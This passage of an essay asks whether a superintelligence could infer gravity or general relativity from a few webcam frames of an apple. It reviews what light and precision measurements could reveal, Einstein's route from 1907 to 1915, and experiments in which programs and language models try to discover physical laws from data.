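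Modern instruments can detect the gravity of much smaller masses. Westphal, Hepach and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of Gravitational Coupling between Millimeter-Sized Masses*, measured the pull of a 92-milligram gold sphere on another of similar size. They moved the first sphere back and forth in a vacuum, with a metal shield between the two, and detected a varying acceleration of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second per second over 350 hours of data. The apples' pull is about a tenth of that, roughly the size of the experiment's systematic uncertainty. A person standing 2.5 metres away pulled on the test sphere as hard as the gold did at its closest, and the team got its best data at night, when Vienna's traffic was light.

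The next step is to measure the gravitational pull between two laboratory objects. *Nanofabricated torsion pendulums for tabletop gravity experiments* (2026) describes a pendulum with an 87-gram mass, nearly as heavy as an apple, hanging from a ribbon 1.8 micrometres thick, and calls such a measurement "well within reach". So the attraction between apple-sized objects is measurable, but only with equipment built for the purpose.

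### A bent blade of grass

Yudkowsky thought a single frame might be enough to guess general relativity if it showed a bent blade of grass. The bend suggests that a steady downward pull acts on things at rest as well as on things that fall.

But a still picture can't reveal how strong the pull is. The shape of a thin, uniform blade fixed at its base depends on one combination of quantities:

λgL³ / B

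Here λ is the blade's mass per unit length, g the strength of gravity, L the length and B the stiffness. If gravity and stiffness both doubled, the picture would be the same. titotal makes the same objection without the formula. A machine could reproduce the look of a lawn with a simple model of sheets that stick together and sag, but that model wouldn't provide the grass's density or explain what holds the grass upright, which depends on structures inside the plant's cells. Real blades also grow curved, and a lawn on a spaceship accelerating at 9.8 m/s² would look the same as one on Earth.

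### What light and colour could add

One of titotal's readers pointed out that an animation need not follow any physics. A commenter agreed that titotal's computer-generated pictures would probably not lead a machine to general relativity, but thought a real photograph might contain traces of the physics that produced it, in the light, the lens and the apple. Several replies to titotal build on this idea.

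They are most convincing about space. titotal grants that two images of a slightly rotated apple could reveal a solid object in three dimensions, because marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, and some disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. In another online discussion, a participant argued that even one image might be enough. A short program that traces rays of light around a red sphere, a green plane, a blue plane and a bright lamp would describe an apple on a lawn in fewer bits than a program that painted all the shading on a flat surface. The opponent objected that only somebody who already knew about three-dimensional scenes would think of such a program. The participant did make it sound too easy, but the program needs only geometry, and a machine with a lot of computing power could plausibly find it.

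The machine could also use shadows to work out the angular size of the light source. The Sun is about half a degree wide, so the shadow of something a metre above the ground has a blurred edge about 9 mm wide, or four or five pixels. But the angular size wouldn't be enough to determine the source's mass or whether it attracts anything.

A webcam doesn't record the spectrum of sunlight, which could otherwise offer a way into quantum physics. Sunlight roughly follows the black-body spectrum, the curve of brightness against wavelength for light from a hot body, and Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900 to explain that curve. For each pixel, a webcam stores only three numbers, each the total light that gets through a filter about 100 nanometres wide. These give two independent ratios. Fitting a temperature uses one and leaves a single number to test the shape of the whole curve, and even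 that test requires knowing the filters and undoing the camera's automatic colour correction. As titotal put it, "you cannot build a spectrum with three points". The commenter he was answering agreed that the task would be much easier with a spectrograph, an instrument that separates light by wavelength.

The dark lines that atoms leave in sunlight are even harder to detect. A line a tenth of a nanometre wide dims a 100-nanometre colour channel by 0.1%, while the smallest step in an 8-bit channel is 0.4% of full brightness. Averaging many pixels could reveal the dimming, but a slightly different filter would have the same effect. Diffraction, the spreading of light waves as they pass through the lens, blurs each point by about one pixel in a typical webcam, so it looks like slightly poor focus.

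Another commenter proposed a route to relativity that doesn't start with gravity. The machine would infer Maxwell's equations from how light falls on the apple, and then infer that the laws of physics keep the same form for all steadily moving observers. The commenter had asked GPT-4, a language model, to play the superintelligence, and its answer included a universal force that attracts objects with mass. That answer is poor evidence because GPT-4 was trained on text full of physics.

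The second half of the route is sound, since Maxwell's equations do contain a fixed speed for light, but the first half is a problem. The equations describe charges, currents and electric and magnetic fields, none of which a webcam measures. A webcam doesn't record the polarisation of light either, and it can't show that light takes time to travel. Light crosses a three-metre room in ten nanoseconds, and a frame lasts about three million times as long. Light therefore appears instantaneous in the video, which is consistent with a world that has no maximum speed.

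The stability of matter seems a better clue, but only to someone who already knows that apples are made of atoms and that atoms contain electrons. Classical physics predicts that the electron in a hydrogen atom should radiate its energy away and spiral into the nucleus in about 10⁻¹¹ seconds, so an apple shouldn't keep its shape for even a fifteenth of a second. In the frames, though, the apple is just a red patch that stays the same shape, and treating it as a rigid ball explains that.

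### Years of video, the night sky and simple instruments

More everyday observation would make the case for Newton much stronger. Years of varied video would show enough colliding balls, rising balloons and swinging pendulums to work out how forces change motion and how air affects it. Gravity is about 0.5% weaker at the equator than at the poles, and even half-second clips could show the difference if the machine knew their scale.

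A pendulum clock is much more sensitive, because a small change in each swing adds up over a day. The French astronomer Jean Richer found in 1672 that a clock set in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator. Taking a clock 3,000 metres up a mountain would slow it by about 40 seconds a day, though the mountain's own pull would cancel part of this.

The Moon provides the best everyday test of the inverse-square law. It is about 60 Earth radii away, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be 60², or 3,600, times smaller than an apple's. The measured acceleration is

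4π²R / T² = 0.0027 metres per second per second

where R is the Moon's distance and T the 27.3 days it takes to go round. Dividing 9.8 by 0.0027 gives about 3,600. The distance is measurable because observers one Earth radius apart see the Moon shifted by about a degree against the stars. That is ten pixels on a webcam with a 60-degree field of view. A machine that watched the sky for years could also follow the planets and check the law over much greater distances.

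An observer with a small telescope and a good clock can even estimate the speed of light. Jupiter's moons pass into its shadow at regular intervals, but observers see this happen up to about 17 minutes later when the Earth is on the far side of its orbit from Jupiter, because the light has further to travel. Showing that light has the same speed for all observers is much harder. The early experiments looked for an effect of about one part in 10⁸, which is the square of the ratio of the Earth's orbital speed to the speed of light.

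The differences between Newton's theory and Einstein's are tiny on this scale. The drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory can't explain is 43 arcseconds a century, or about an eighth of a webcam pixel. Starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-hundredth of a pixel, and the bending is visible only during an eclipse. General relativity also predicts that a clock on the 3,000-metre mountain gains about 28 nanoseconds a day over one at sea level. An atomic clock can detect that, but a quartz watch may drift by half a second a day.

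### The equal fall of all bodies

One fact central to general relativity, that all bodies fall at the same rate, is much easier to discover. According to *Resource Letter PTG-1* (2010), a guide to tests of gravity, the "geometric" approach to gravitation rests on the equivalence principle, which includes this fact.

A film of one apple can't show that objects fall at the same rate whatever their mass, and everyday experience seems to contradict it. An iron ball lands before a feather, though *Post-Newtonian Gravity in Cosmology* (2017) points out that air resistance normally accounts for such differences. One of titotal's readers also noted that a couple of frames don't reveal an object's mass, so as far as the film shows, the apple could be as light as a helium balloon.

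Newton compared how different materials fall by using two pendulums made from identical wooden boxes on equal threads, so that air slowed both alike. He filled the boxes with equal weights of different materials, including gold, lead, salt and wheat. If one material fell with an acceleration one part in a thousand greater, its pendulum would be a quarter of a swing ahead after 500 swings. A webcam could easily record that, so a machine could do Newton's test if somebody set up the pendulums for it or it could do so itself.

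*Astronomical Tests of the Einstein Equivalence Principle* puts the accuracy of Newton's tests at about one part in a thousand. In the nineteenth century the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel improved on this with more precise pendulums and materials including marble, clay and water. *Precision Gravity Tests and the Einstein Equivalence Principle* (2020) gives his accuracy as 2 parts in 100,000.

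The physicist Loránd Eötvös did far better by replacing the pendulums with a torsion balance, with different materials at the two ends of its arm. Gravity pulls on each material in proportion to its gravitational mass, while the outward push from the Earth's rotation is proportional to its inertial mass. Away from the poles and the equator, these two forces don't act along the same line. If the ratio of the two masses depended on the material, the arm would twist, and turning the apparatus around would reverse the twist. *Relevance of the weak equivalence principle and experiments to test it* (2017) explains why this works so well. Parallel forces on the two ends don't twist the arm even when they differ in size, so the balance responds only to a difference in their direction.

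The most precise test so far used a satellite. *MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris and colleagues, 2022) compared how a titanium alloy cylinder and a platinum alloy one fell around the Earth, and found no difference. About two thirds of the mission's five months of free-fall data came from this pair. The rest came from two cylinders of the same platinum alloy, which served as a reference.

| Test | Method | Precision |
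|---|---|---|
| Newton, 1680s | pendulums | 1 part in 10³ |
| Bessel, 1830s | pendulums | 2 parts in 10⁵ |
| Eötvös, 1890 | torsion balance | 5 parts in 10⁸ |
| Eötvös and colleagues, 1906–1909 | torsion balance | 3 to 5 parts in 10⁹ |
| MICROSCOPE, 2022 | satellite | about 3 parts in 10¹⁵ |

How much equal fall favours Einstein depends on how the reasoner writes Newton's theory. If gravitational and inertial mass are separate quantities that could have any ratio, their equality to one part in a thousand is a surprising coincidence, which gives about 10 bits of evidence for a theory that requires it. Eötvös's first result would give about 24. But a machine that prefers short hypotheses would probably use one kind of mass in both of Newton's equations, since that takes fewer symbols. This version predicts equal fall as firmly as general relativity does, so even the satellite's result would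 not change the odds between the two theories.

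## How Einstein reached general relativity

### A theory with a variable speed of light

Einstein took equal fall seriously because the obvious ways of fitting gravity into special relativity violated it. In 1907 he wrote a review article that checked each branch of physics against special relativity, which he had published two years earlier. Electricity and magnetism needed no changes, but gravity did. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on the Earth instantaneously, but special relativity has no single "now" that covers both places. The simplest fix was to have the pull travel at the speed of light, so the Earth would respond about eight minutes late if the Sun moved. The mathematicians Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski expected this to work.

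The historian of science John Norton writes in *Einstein for Everyone* that Einstein was bothered by how bodies fall in the repaired theories. In the simplest case, a body moving sideways falls slightly more slowly than one dropped from rest. The difference is about the square of the ratio of the body's speed to the speed of light, or one part in 10¹¹ for a rifle bullet, which is far too small for anyone to measure. Other physicists knew about the effect and ignored it, but Einstein concluded that gravity needed a theory beyond special relativity.

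He then saw new meaning in the fact that people in free fall don't feel their own weight, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. This led him to the equivalence principle, which he applied to light and clocks as well as to falling bodies. Light follows a curved path when seen from inside an accelerating box, so gravity should bend light. A clock near the floor of the box runs slower than one near the ceiling, so gravity should slow clocks and make light from the Sun redder by about one part in two million.

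The box gave Einstein one example of a gravitational field that agreed with special relativity and made all bodies fall alike, and he tried to generalise from it. In February 1912 he submitted a theory of fields that don't change with time. The speed of light c varies from place to place and replaces Newton's gravitational potential, the quantity whose slope gives the force:

Δc = kcσ

Here σ is the density of matter and k is a constant. Δc measures how much the value of c at a point differs from the average around it. Newton's theory has an equation of the same form, but without the c on the right.

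That extra c caused trouble within a month. Einstein calculated that masses attached to a rigid, weightless frame would start to move by themselves, which violates the conservation of momentum. He tried to save the equation by giving weight to the stress in the frame, and then by changing the formulas for momentum and force. Neither worked, so in March he added a term:

Δc = k(cσ + energy density of the gravitational field)

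The new equation restored conservation and made gravity's own energy a source of gravity. But it required √c to increase in proportion to height, whereas in the accelerating box c itself does. The two agree only over a very small region. In *Einstein’s Conflicting Heuristics*, Norton (2020) finds the same pattern throughout Einstein's search. Einstein always presented the equivalence principle as his foundation, but he kept the conservation of energy and momentum whenever the two conflicted.

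### The equations Einstein rejected

Einstein moved to Zurich in August 1912 and soon realised that he could describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime. In the early pages of a surviving notebook from the following months, he asks beginner's questions, such as whether a simple expression built from the metric keeps its value when the coordinates change. His old school friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, then found the tool Einstein needed, the Riemann tensor, in a 1901 article by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita. This array of quantities fully describes curvature in any coordinates. Einstein condensed it into the Ricci tensor Rμν, the main ingredient of his final equation.

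Any candidate also had to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. For the Ricci tensor, this meant removing three of its four second-derivative terms. Einstein found a choice of coordinates that did this and wrote "The result is certain" at the bottom of the page, but he gave up the idea a few pages later.

Norton points to a mistaken assumption on the page where this happened. Einstein assumed that in a weak, unchanging field only one of the metric's ten components varies, the one that sets the rate of clocks, so space stays flat. In general relativity, space curves too. The assumption was enough to defeat the attempt, though Norton leaves open whether it was the direct cause. Einstein tried two more versions based on the Riemann tensor and abandoned both, and historians still disagree about why he dropped the first. According to Janssen and Renn's *Untying the Knot* (2004), the notebook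 shows that he considered the field equations of general relativity about three years before he published them.

Watching apples fall could not have exposed this mistake, because slow bodies respond almost entirely to the clock component. Einstein later explained to his friend Michele Besso that this is why Newton's theory can be so simple. Light responds equally to the clock component and the curvature of space, so assuming that space is flat halves the predicted bending of starlight near the Sun. The German astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to the Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russian authorities interned him.

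### Eighteen arcseconds

In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a theory that historians call *Entwurf* ("outline"), after the first word of the paper's title. It already had curved spacetime, but its field equations differed from those of general relativity. Einstein derived them by requiring energy and momentum to be conserved, a method he had learned in 1912. The equations held only in some coordinate systems. Under them, the field in a uniformly accelerating box didn't count as a gravitational field, so the equivalence principle in its original form now failed completely.

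Einstein tested the theory on Mercury. The planet's orbit is an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun, the perihelion, slowly shifts. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this motion a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the observed motion was larger by 45 ± 5 arcseconds. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced a discrepancy in 1859. He had earlier predicted Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so he suspected unseen matter near the Sun, and astronomers searched for a planet they called Vulcan.

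In June 1913 Einstein and Besso calculated how much the *Entwurf* theory would add to the motion of Mercury's perihelion. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, reconstruct the calculation from about 50 surviving pages. The first answer was 1,821 arcseconds, more than three times the effect of all the other planets, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" next to it. They had made the Earth's volume ten times too large, which made the Sun's mass ten times too large, and the formula squares that mass. The right answer was 18 arcseconds, less than half of what they needed. They checked whether the Sun's rotation could supply the rest, but its effect was far too small and in the wrong direction.

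Einstein said nothing publicly about the 18 arcseconds and kept the theory for two more years. Janssen and Renn think keeping it was rational, since a result of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory but a shortfall might have had another cause. Two errors also made him less likely to abandon it. A slip in a calculation convinced him that the theory handled rotation properly, and a faulty argument, known as the hole argument, persuaded him that equations valid in all coordinate systems couldn't be physically acceptable.

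### Four papers in four weeks

By the autumn of 1915 Einstein had found that the theory failed on rotation and that his proof of its uniqueness was flawed. He also knew that David Hilbert, a leading mathematician, was working on the same problem. In November he presented four papers to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, one each week.

In his paper of 4 November, Einstein returned to equations that hold in many more coordinate systems. Janssen and Renn point out that he could get them from the *Entwurf* formalism by replacing one quantity, so his work on conservation in the old theory carried over. On 11 November he set the Ricci tensor proportional to the energy and momentum of matter. This equation works in all coordinate systems, but he had to assume that all matter is ultimately electromagnetic. On 18 November he announced that the new theory makes Mercury's perihelion advance an extra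 43 arcseconds a century. On 25 November he added the missing term, which made the assumption about matter unnecessary.

Hilbert congratulated Einstein on the Mercury result and marvelled at how fast he could calculate. Einstein did not mention that he had done a very similar calculation with Besso in 1913. His speed that week depended partly on work he had finished two years earlier, which timing him would have missed.

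The Mercury result could not distinguish the equations of 11 November from those of 25 November, because the two sets are identical in empty space, where Mercury moves. But the calculation showed Einstein that space near the Sun is curved even in the first approximation, so he dropped the assumption that had misled him since 1912.

### What Einstein had and a webcam lacks

| What Einstein had | How he used it |
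|---|---|
| Maxwell's equations | as a model for a theory of fields |
| Special relativity | it conflicted with Newton's gravity and started the search |
| Conservation of energy and momentum | to derive field equations and reject bad ones |
| Newton's law of gravity | as the result that any new theory must give for weak fields |
| Riemann's geometry, with the later methods of Ricci and Levi-Civita | to write laws for curved spacetime |
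| Tests of equal fall to a few parts in 10⁹ | as his main guide from experiment |
| Mercury's anomaly | as a reason to drop one theory and trust the next |

Mercury's anomaly is the only item in the table that revealed a failure of Newton's theory. The others either showed Einstein what laws of physics are generally like or gave him the mathematics to write a new one.

Yudkowsky builds his interpretation on this in *Einstein's Speed*, where he argues that Einstein learned what physical laws have in common from the ones already known, and used that to predict the next one. He imagines another Earth where physicists add one correction factor after another to explain away Mercury's drift and, later, the behaviour of clocks in aeroplanes, until somebody combines the factors into general relativity. People there would insist that not even a perfect Bayesian superintelligence could have found the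 theory from Mercury alone, and Yudkowsky presents Einstein's success as evidence that they would be wrong.

Einstein tried few theories, which supports the idea that he was selecting hypotheses well. Between 1912 and 1915 he published six sets of field equations, and the notebook contains a few more serious candidates. If general relativity takes even 80 bits to specify, a blind search would have to go through about 10²⁴ candidates. He must have ruled out nearly all of them without writing them down.

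Einstein made several serious mistakes on the way to general relativity, and an observation he already had helped him recover. He tested the *Entwurf* theory on Mercury in 1913, and in November 1915 he gave its result of 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons for abandoning it. Yudkowsky writes that Einstein reasoned for years without a mistake that needed further experiments to correct, and that, to his knowledge, Einstein used Mercury only at the end. The second claim is wrong, and the first is right only in the narrow sense that Einstein needed no new measurement.

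Some of Einstein's beliefs about what physical laws should be like were wrong, too. He wanted the distribution of matter to completely determine which motions count as unaccelerated, but in general relativity it doesn't. He also hoped to make all motion relative by allowing any coordinates, but the physicist Erich Kretschmann objected in 1917 that almost any theory can be written that way. Norton gives much of the credit to the more ordinary requirements of conservation and agreement with Newton. Both had support from experience that three frames of an apple wouldn't provide.

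*Einstein's Arrogance* supposes that general relativity needs 29.3 bits of evidence to single it out. It would be a strange coincidence if Einstein had collected 29.5, just enough to think of the theory but not enough to trust it. Yudkowsky infers that Einstein probably had far more evidence than a perfect reasoner would need to be nearly certain. The notebook complicates this, because finding a theory did not make Einstein confident in it. He had the main ingredient of the right equations by early 1913 but then trusted the wrong ones. The episode does support Yudkowsky's other point, that even Einstein used his evidence inefficiently.

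### Zahavy's missing step

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes abduction, which proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact, from induction, which finds rules in data, and deduction, which works out the consequences of premises. He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because there was too little data. Newton's theory fitted nearly all the observations, so a machine trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost none left to correct.

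Einstein could have done much of the later work by deduction. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive the theory if someone gave it the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, but he thinks it lacks the ability to come up with those assumptions. In his account, Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining the physical experience of falling and accelerating, which language models can't do because they handle only symbols. He proposes connecting them to simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift.

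Yudkowsky also calls Einstein's reasoning induction, but he counts the known laws of physics as data, whereas Zahavy counts measurements. This difference explains much of their disagreement about whether Einstein had enough data.

Zahavy considers a similar objection. Even with few measurements to compress, Einstein might have been looking for a shorter description of physics, since one account of inertia and gravity is simpler than two. Zahavy answers that the theory looks simple only in hindsight, and that Einstein abandoned tensors and wrote incorrect equations on the way to it. He adds that a machine optimizing for compression might instead patch Newton's theory by adding a planet like Vulcan, because curved geometry complicates the description before simplifying it.

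The point about hindsight is weak, because a searcher who is looking for simplicity can still search messily. Any search with limited computing power goes through bad candidates, even if it ranks them by description length.

Newton's theory is even easier to patch than Zahavy suggests. A Newtonian program can store Mercury's missing 45 arcseconds in about ten bits, without adding the planet Vulcan. Those bits and a short instruction to apply them probably take less space than the code for curvature. Requiring agreement with special relativity would not have singled out general relativity either. By 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory that obeyed special relativity and made bodies fall alike, using one varying quantity where Einstein's theory uses ten. It shifts Mercury's perihelion about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction, but another stored number could correct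 that. It also predicts that starlight doesn't bend, but nobody measured the bending until 1919. A machine that compressed the physics of 1915 might well have chosen Nordström's theory.

So Zahavy's answer holds for compression, but it doesn't establish that language models can't propose the equivalence principle. Einstein had a reason for the principle that anyone could write down: the relativistic versions of Newton's theory broke the rule that all bodies fall at the same rate. One can also arrive at the box thought experiment by changing to accelerating coordinates, without any sensation of falling. *LLMs can't jump* is a position paper and reports no experiment in which a model tried to propose the principle.

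### What faster calculation could have saved

| Period | What held Einstein up | Would faster calculation have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 to summer 1912 | he had not yet connected gravity with curved spacetime | very little |
| August 1912 to spring 1913 | unfamiliar mathematics and the assumption of flat space | yes, by some months |
| Spring 1913 to October 1915 | the *Entwurf* theory | yes, probably by most of this time |
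| November 1915 | the last corrections | by days or weeks |

Einstein's calculations did not slow him down in the first five years. He found the fault in his 1912 equation within a month, and he worked on gravity only part of the time. Yudkowsky says Einstein spent several years learning the mathematics of curved spacetime, but Einstein's notebook suggests he could use it within months.

A machine could have shortened the two and a half years after that. The Ricci tensor that Einstein rejected gives the same equations in empty space as the final theory, so it also gives 43 arcseconds for Mercury. In June 1913 he and Besso used a method for calculating the orbit on the *Entwurf* equations. A machine that applied this method to every candidate in the notebook, without assuming flat space, would have found the match that summer. A notes page that Besso dated 28 August 1913 seems to record an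 early form of the hole argument, so the match could have come before Einstein had that reason to distrust the right equations. A machine would also have caught the mistake about rotation.

Hilbert's work gives a rough idea of how long it takes to find the field equations once someone has Einstein's ideas. He heard Einstein lecture on the *Entwurf* theory in the summer of 1915 and submitted a paper with equations closely related to Einstein's final ones on 20 November, although historians dispute how complete the submitted version was.

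Faster calculation could therefore have saved perhaps a third of the eight years. The rest depended mainly on two ideas, that acceleration can produce the same effects as gravity and that gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Einstein wrote in 1950 that without the first idea, "no reasonable person" would have arrived at the second. Norton suggests that the equality of gravitational and inertial mass might have been a sufficient clue by itself, but he doubts that he or Einstein could know.

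## Experiments in which machines look for laws in measurements

Einstein started from laws that other people had found. Several groups have built programs that look for laws directly in measurements, which is closer to what Yudkowsky's superintelligence would have to do. But in most of these experiments, people chose what to measure and which formulas the program could try. Those choices can eliminate most of the wrong hypotheses before the program starts.

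### The Cornell pendulum

In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that found laws in the motion of real pendulums and spring-driven carts, using positions recorded by motion-tracking equipment. The program searched for invariants, quantities that stay constant throughout the motion, as energy does. It made random formulas out of the measured variables, constants, arithmetic operations and functions such as sine, kept the best ones, and varied and recombined them. Some formulas are constant for trivial reasons (sin²θ + cos²θ always equals 1), so Schmidt and Lipson also required a formula to predict how the variables change in relation to one another.

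Science Focus, a popular science magazine, lists the conservation of momentum and Newton's second law among the results. The program found energy laws when given positions and velocities, and equations of motion when also given accelerations.

The same year, a contributor to an online discussion cited the result in support of the claim about the apple. A sceptic replied that anyone can get impressive results by giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis and then acting surprised when it finds the last one. The Cornell team had reduced the scene to a few variables and told the program to look for conserved quantities in a system that has them. They had also used heavy parts and short recordings, so air resistance hardly mattered. Yudkowsky called the experiment "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support what he had said about a superintelligence.

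The contributor answered that a video would have contained more information than the positions and velocities. That is true, but the sceptic meant the work of extracting those few numbers from the video. They also disagreed about whether the program could cope with significant air resistance. They talked about sending that question to Cornell, but apparently neither did.

The contributor's last, more modest argument was that if a machine can do simple things far faster than people, we should think it more likely that a superintelligence could do hard ones. Perhaps it is slightly more likely, but the pendulum experiment mainly shows fast hypothesis search. It did not test the sceptic's question of whether a machine that had the right equations would look for a heavy pendulum.

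### Bouncing balls and real planets

In 2018, Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented the "AI Physicist", a program that learned from the successive positions of a ball in simulated two-dimensional worlds. Different regions of these worlds had different laws, such as gravity in one and an electromagnetic field in another. The program trained several small theories at once and let each specialise in the region it predicted best. It then shortened the theories, for instance by replacing 1.9999 with 2, merged those that had the same form, and kept old ones to try in new worlds.

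Wu and Tegmark gave their program general guidance instead of a list of physical formulas, so it had more to find than the Cornell program. But the guidance suited the worlds they had built, which consisted of regions with short laws and simple constants. The program also received only the ball's coordinates, so it didn't have to pick out the ball from other data.

In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of positions of the Sun, the planets and the large moons, then searched for a formula that matched the forces inside the network. The formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the network also estimated the masses of the bodies. However, the team had built in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction, so the only part of the law left to find was how the force depends on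 mass and distance.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues left out those assumptions. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens (the units in which such a network processes data). It predicted each planet's next position almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

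To find out whether it had learned Newton's law on the way, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A network that already represented masses and distances should need few examples. They then searched for a formula that matched its answers, and repeated this on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was

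F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which, like two of the others, does not contain the distance at all.

The formula search was not the problem, because it found Newton's law all five times when the team applied it to the answers of a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities. The search had the two masses and the distance as variables, and could combine them using addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses.

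With this list we can calculate how much the choice of variables and formulas is worth. Counting a constant, there are ten symbols to choose from, and Newton's law needs eight of them:

m₁ × m₂ × inverse(r × r)

There are 10⁸ sequences of eight symbols, so picking out this one takes about 27 bits. A laptop could try them all in minutes. The sceptic's general idea is right, though the 89 bits out of 90 were a figure of speech. Once somebody has decided that the answer is a short formula in two masses and a distance, even blind search will find it.

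The experiment has a weakness. Because all bodies fall alike (the equivalence principle), a light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's mass, so its orbit reveals its acceleration but not the force on it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network the true force at two moments in each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose paths do depend on both masses. They got the formula F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

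A smaller test used three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The models were not told that these numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models had certainly been trained on text about Newton's law of gravitation.

Zahavy cites the transformer result as evidence that systems that learn from data risk finding shortcuts instead of causal laws. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, suggest that the outcome depends on how the network is set up. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as an unrelated symbol, so the network first had to learn which positions were close together. It never learned this accurately enough to calculate distances. Liu and colleagues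 used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from growing.

They then varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100, it represented the size and shape of the planet's ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had described orbits in 1609. With only two, it represented the force. The reason is the second difference from the falling apple. In Newton's mechanics the next position is approximately

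x₃ = 2x₂ − x₁ + aΔt²

so a network that knows only x₁ and x₂ has to supply the acceleration a itself.

This is a neat result, but the experimenters contributed a lot to it. They chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs two. They also gave every simulated star the same mass. If the masses had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out the acceleration. The network outputs only positions, so they had to search inside it for the force, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of probing requires knowing what to look for.

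The network given 100 positions also made better predictions. A system optimized only for accuracy would therefore keep Kepler's ellipses and never need Newton's force.

### Kepler's ellipses under a false name

Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses from about two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Pavel Panchekha tested whether a language model could do the same without recognising the problem. He simulated two planets like Earth and Mars for 30 years and recorded where the sun, the other planet and a pole star would appear in the sky. This produced about 15,000 observations, which were more numerous and more precise than Tycho's.

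He removed the labels and gave the file to ChatGPT Pro, describing it as measurements by three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment. He added that the underlying model was very simple and almost geometrical. ChatGPT Pro had to choose its own variables and formulas, so the experiment tested how well it selected hypotheses as well as how well it calculated.

ChatGPT worked for 67 minutes. It found the yearly cycle and tried adding more and more circular motions, much as ancient astronomers did. It then reached a circle whose centre moves around another circle, which is essentially Copernicus's system of planets going round the Sun. It did not find the ellipses, and its final report had little about the second planet.

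The model noticed that one signal repeats every 2.1 years, which is how often the Earth overtakes Mars. Panchekha thinks the model came very close here, but he mistakes this interval for the length of Mars's orbit, which is about 1.9 years. Kepler's method relied on comparing observations one Martian year apart, so the model had not found the interval Kepler used.

An orbit like Mars's is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, so a circle with a shifted centre fits it well. Kepler faced the same difficulty, but he knew that his angles were directions in the sky, whereas ChatGPT treated the height above the horizon as a distance from a central point. It lacked the bridge rules, and the false story about circuits made them harder to guess. When Panchekha told it that the answer was a spherical view of two combined ellipses, it ran for another 41 minutes and reported that the data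 supported this. He concedes that he may have accidentally made the task too hard. The experiment was also a single run of one model.

### From video to equations

None of these machines had to interpret a picture. *PhySimCode* (2026), a paper on turning videos of physical events into computer programs, describes Physics 101 (2016) as an early collection of videos for this purpose. Physics 101 has 17,408 clips of 101 objects sliding, colliding, hanging from springs or falling. In 2019 a system called Visual Physics produced equations from video. Software first drew a box around the moving object in each frame, and the system then searched for the equation's form and constants.

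Later systems still separate finding the object from finding the law. *Physics-Grounded Motion Forecasting via Equation Discovery for Trajectory-Guided Image-to-Video Generation* (2025) describes an evolutionary search that extracts equations of motion from one or a few video clips. This fits Yudkowsky's view that finding the laws themselves doesn't take much data. But the search works on an object's path, which something else has to extract first.

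Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel2Phys*, use cooperating language models to look for laws. One model plans, and three others extract variables, propose equations and test them. To track moving objects, the system outlines the objects in each image with a program called Segment Anything and records the centre of each one that moves. A standard method then takes a list of candidate terms, including powers, products, sines and exponentials, and picks the few that best explain how the positions change. If the list had 20 terms and the right equation used two, there would be 190 possible pairs, and picking the right one would take less than 8 bits of information.

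Across their test videos, Li and colleagues report 45% smaller errors in long-range predictions than other methods. But their method relies on more observations than those videos, because it uses Segment Anything, which Meta trained on 11 million images. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would have to learn what an object is from its three frames.

*Pixel2Phys* has another method for scenes without trackable objects, such as noisy laboratory recordings. A network compresses each frame into a few numbers, the system looks for an equation that links them, and the network then adjusts the numbers to fit the equation better. Here the machine itself chooses the variables, but people still supply the list of terms and the assumption that a short equation exists.

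Models trained on a lot of video don't necessarily learn to measure gravity. In *PhysEditWorld* (2026), a vision-language model had to say whether gravity in short video game clips was low, normal or high. It was right 24.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. After training on labelled clips, it was right 95.3% of the time and usually estimated the strength of gravity to within 10%. So the clips contained the information, but the model needed people to point out that gravity was what varied. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models trained only to predict pixels and found that they reproduce physical laws "to varying degrees".

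### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

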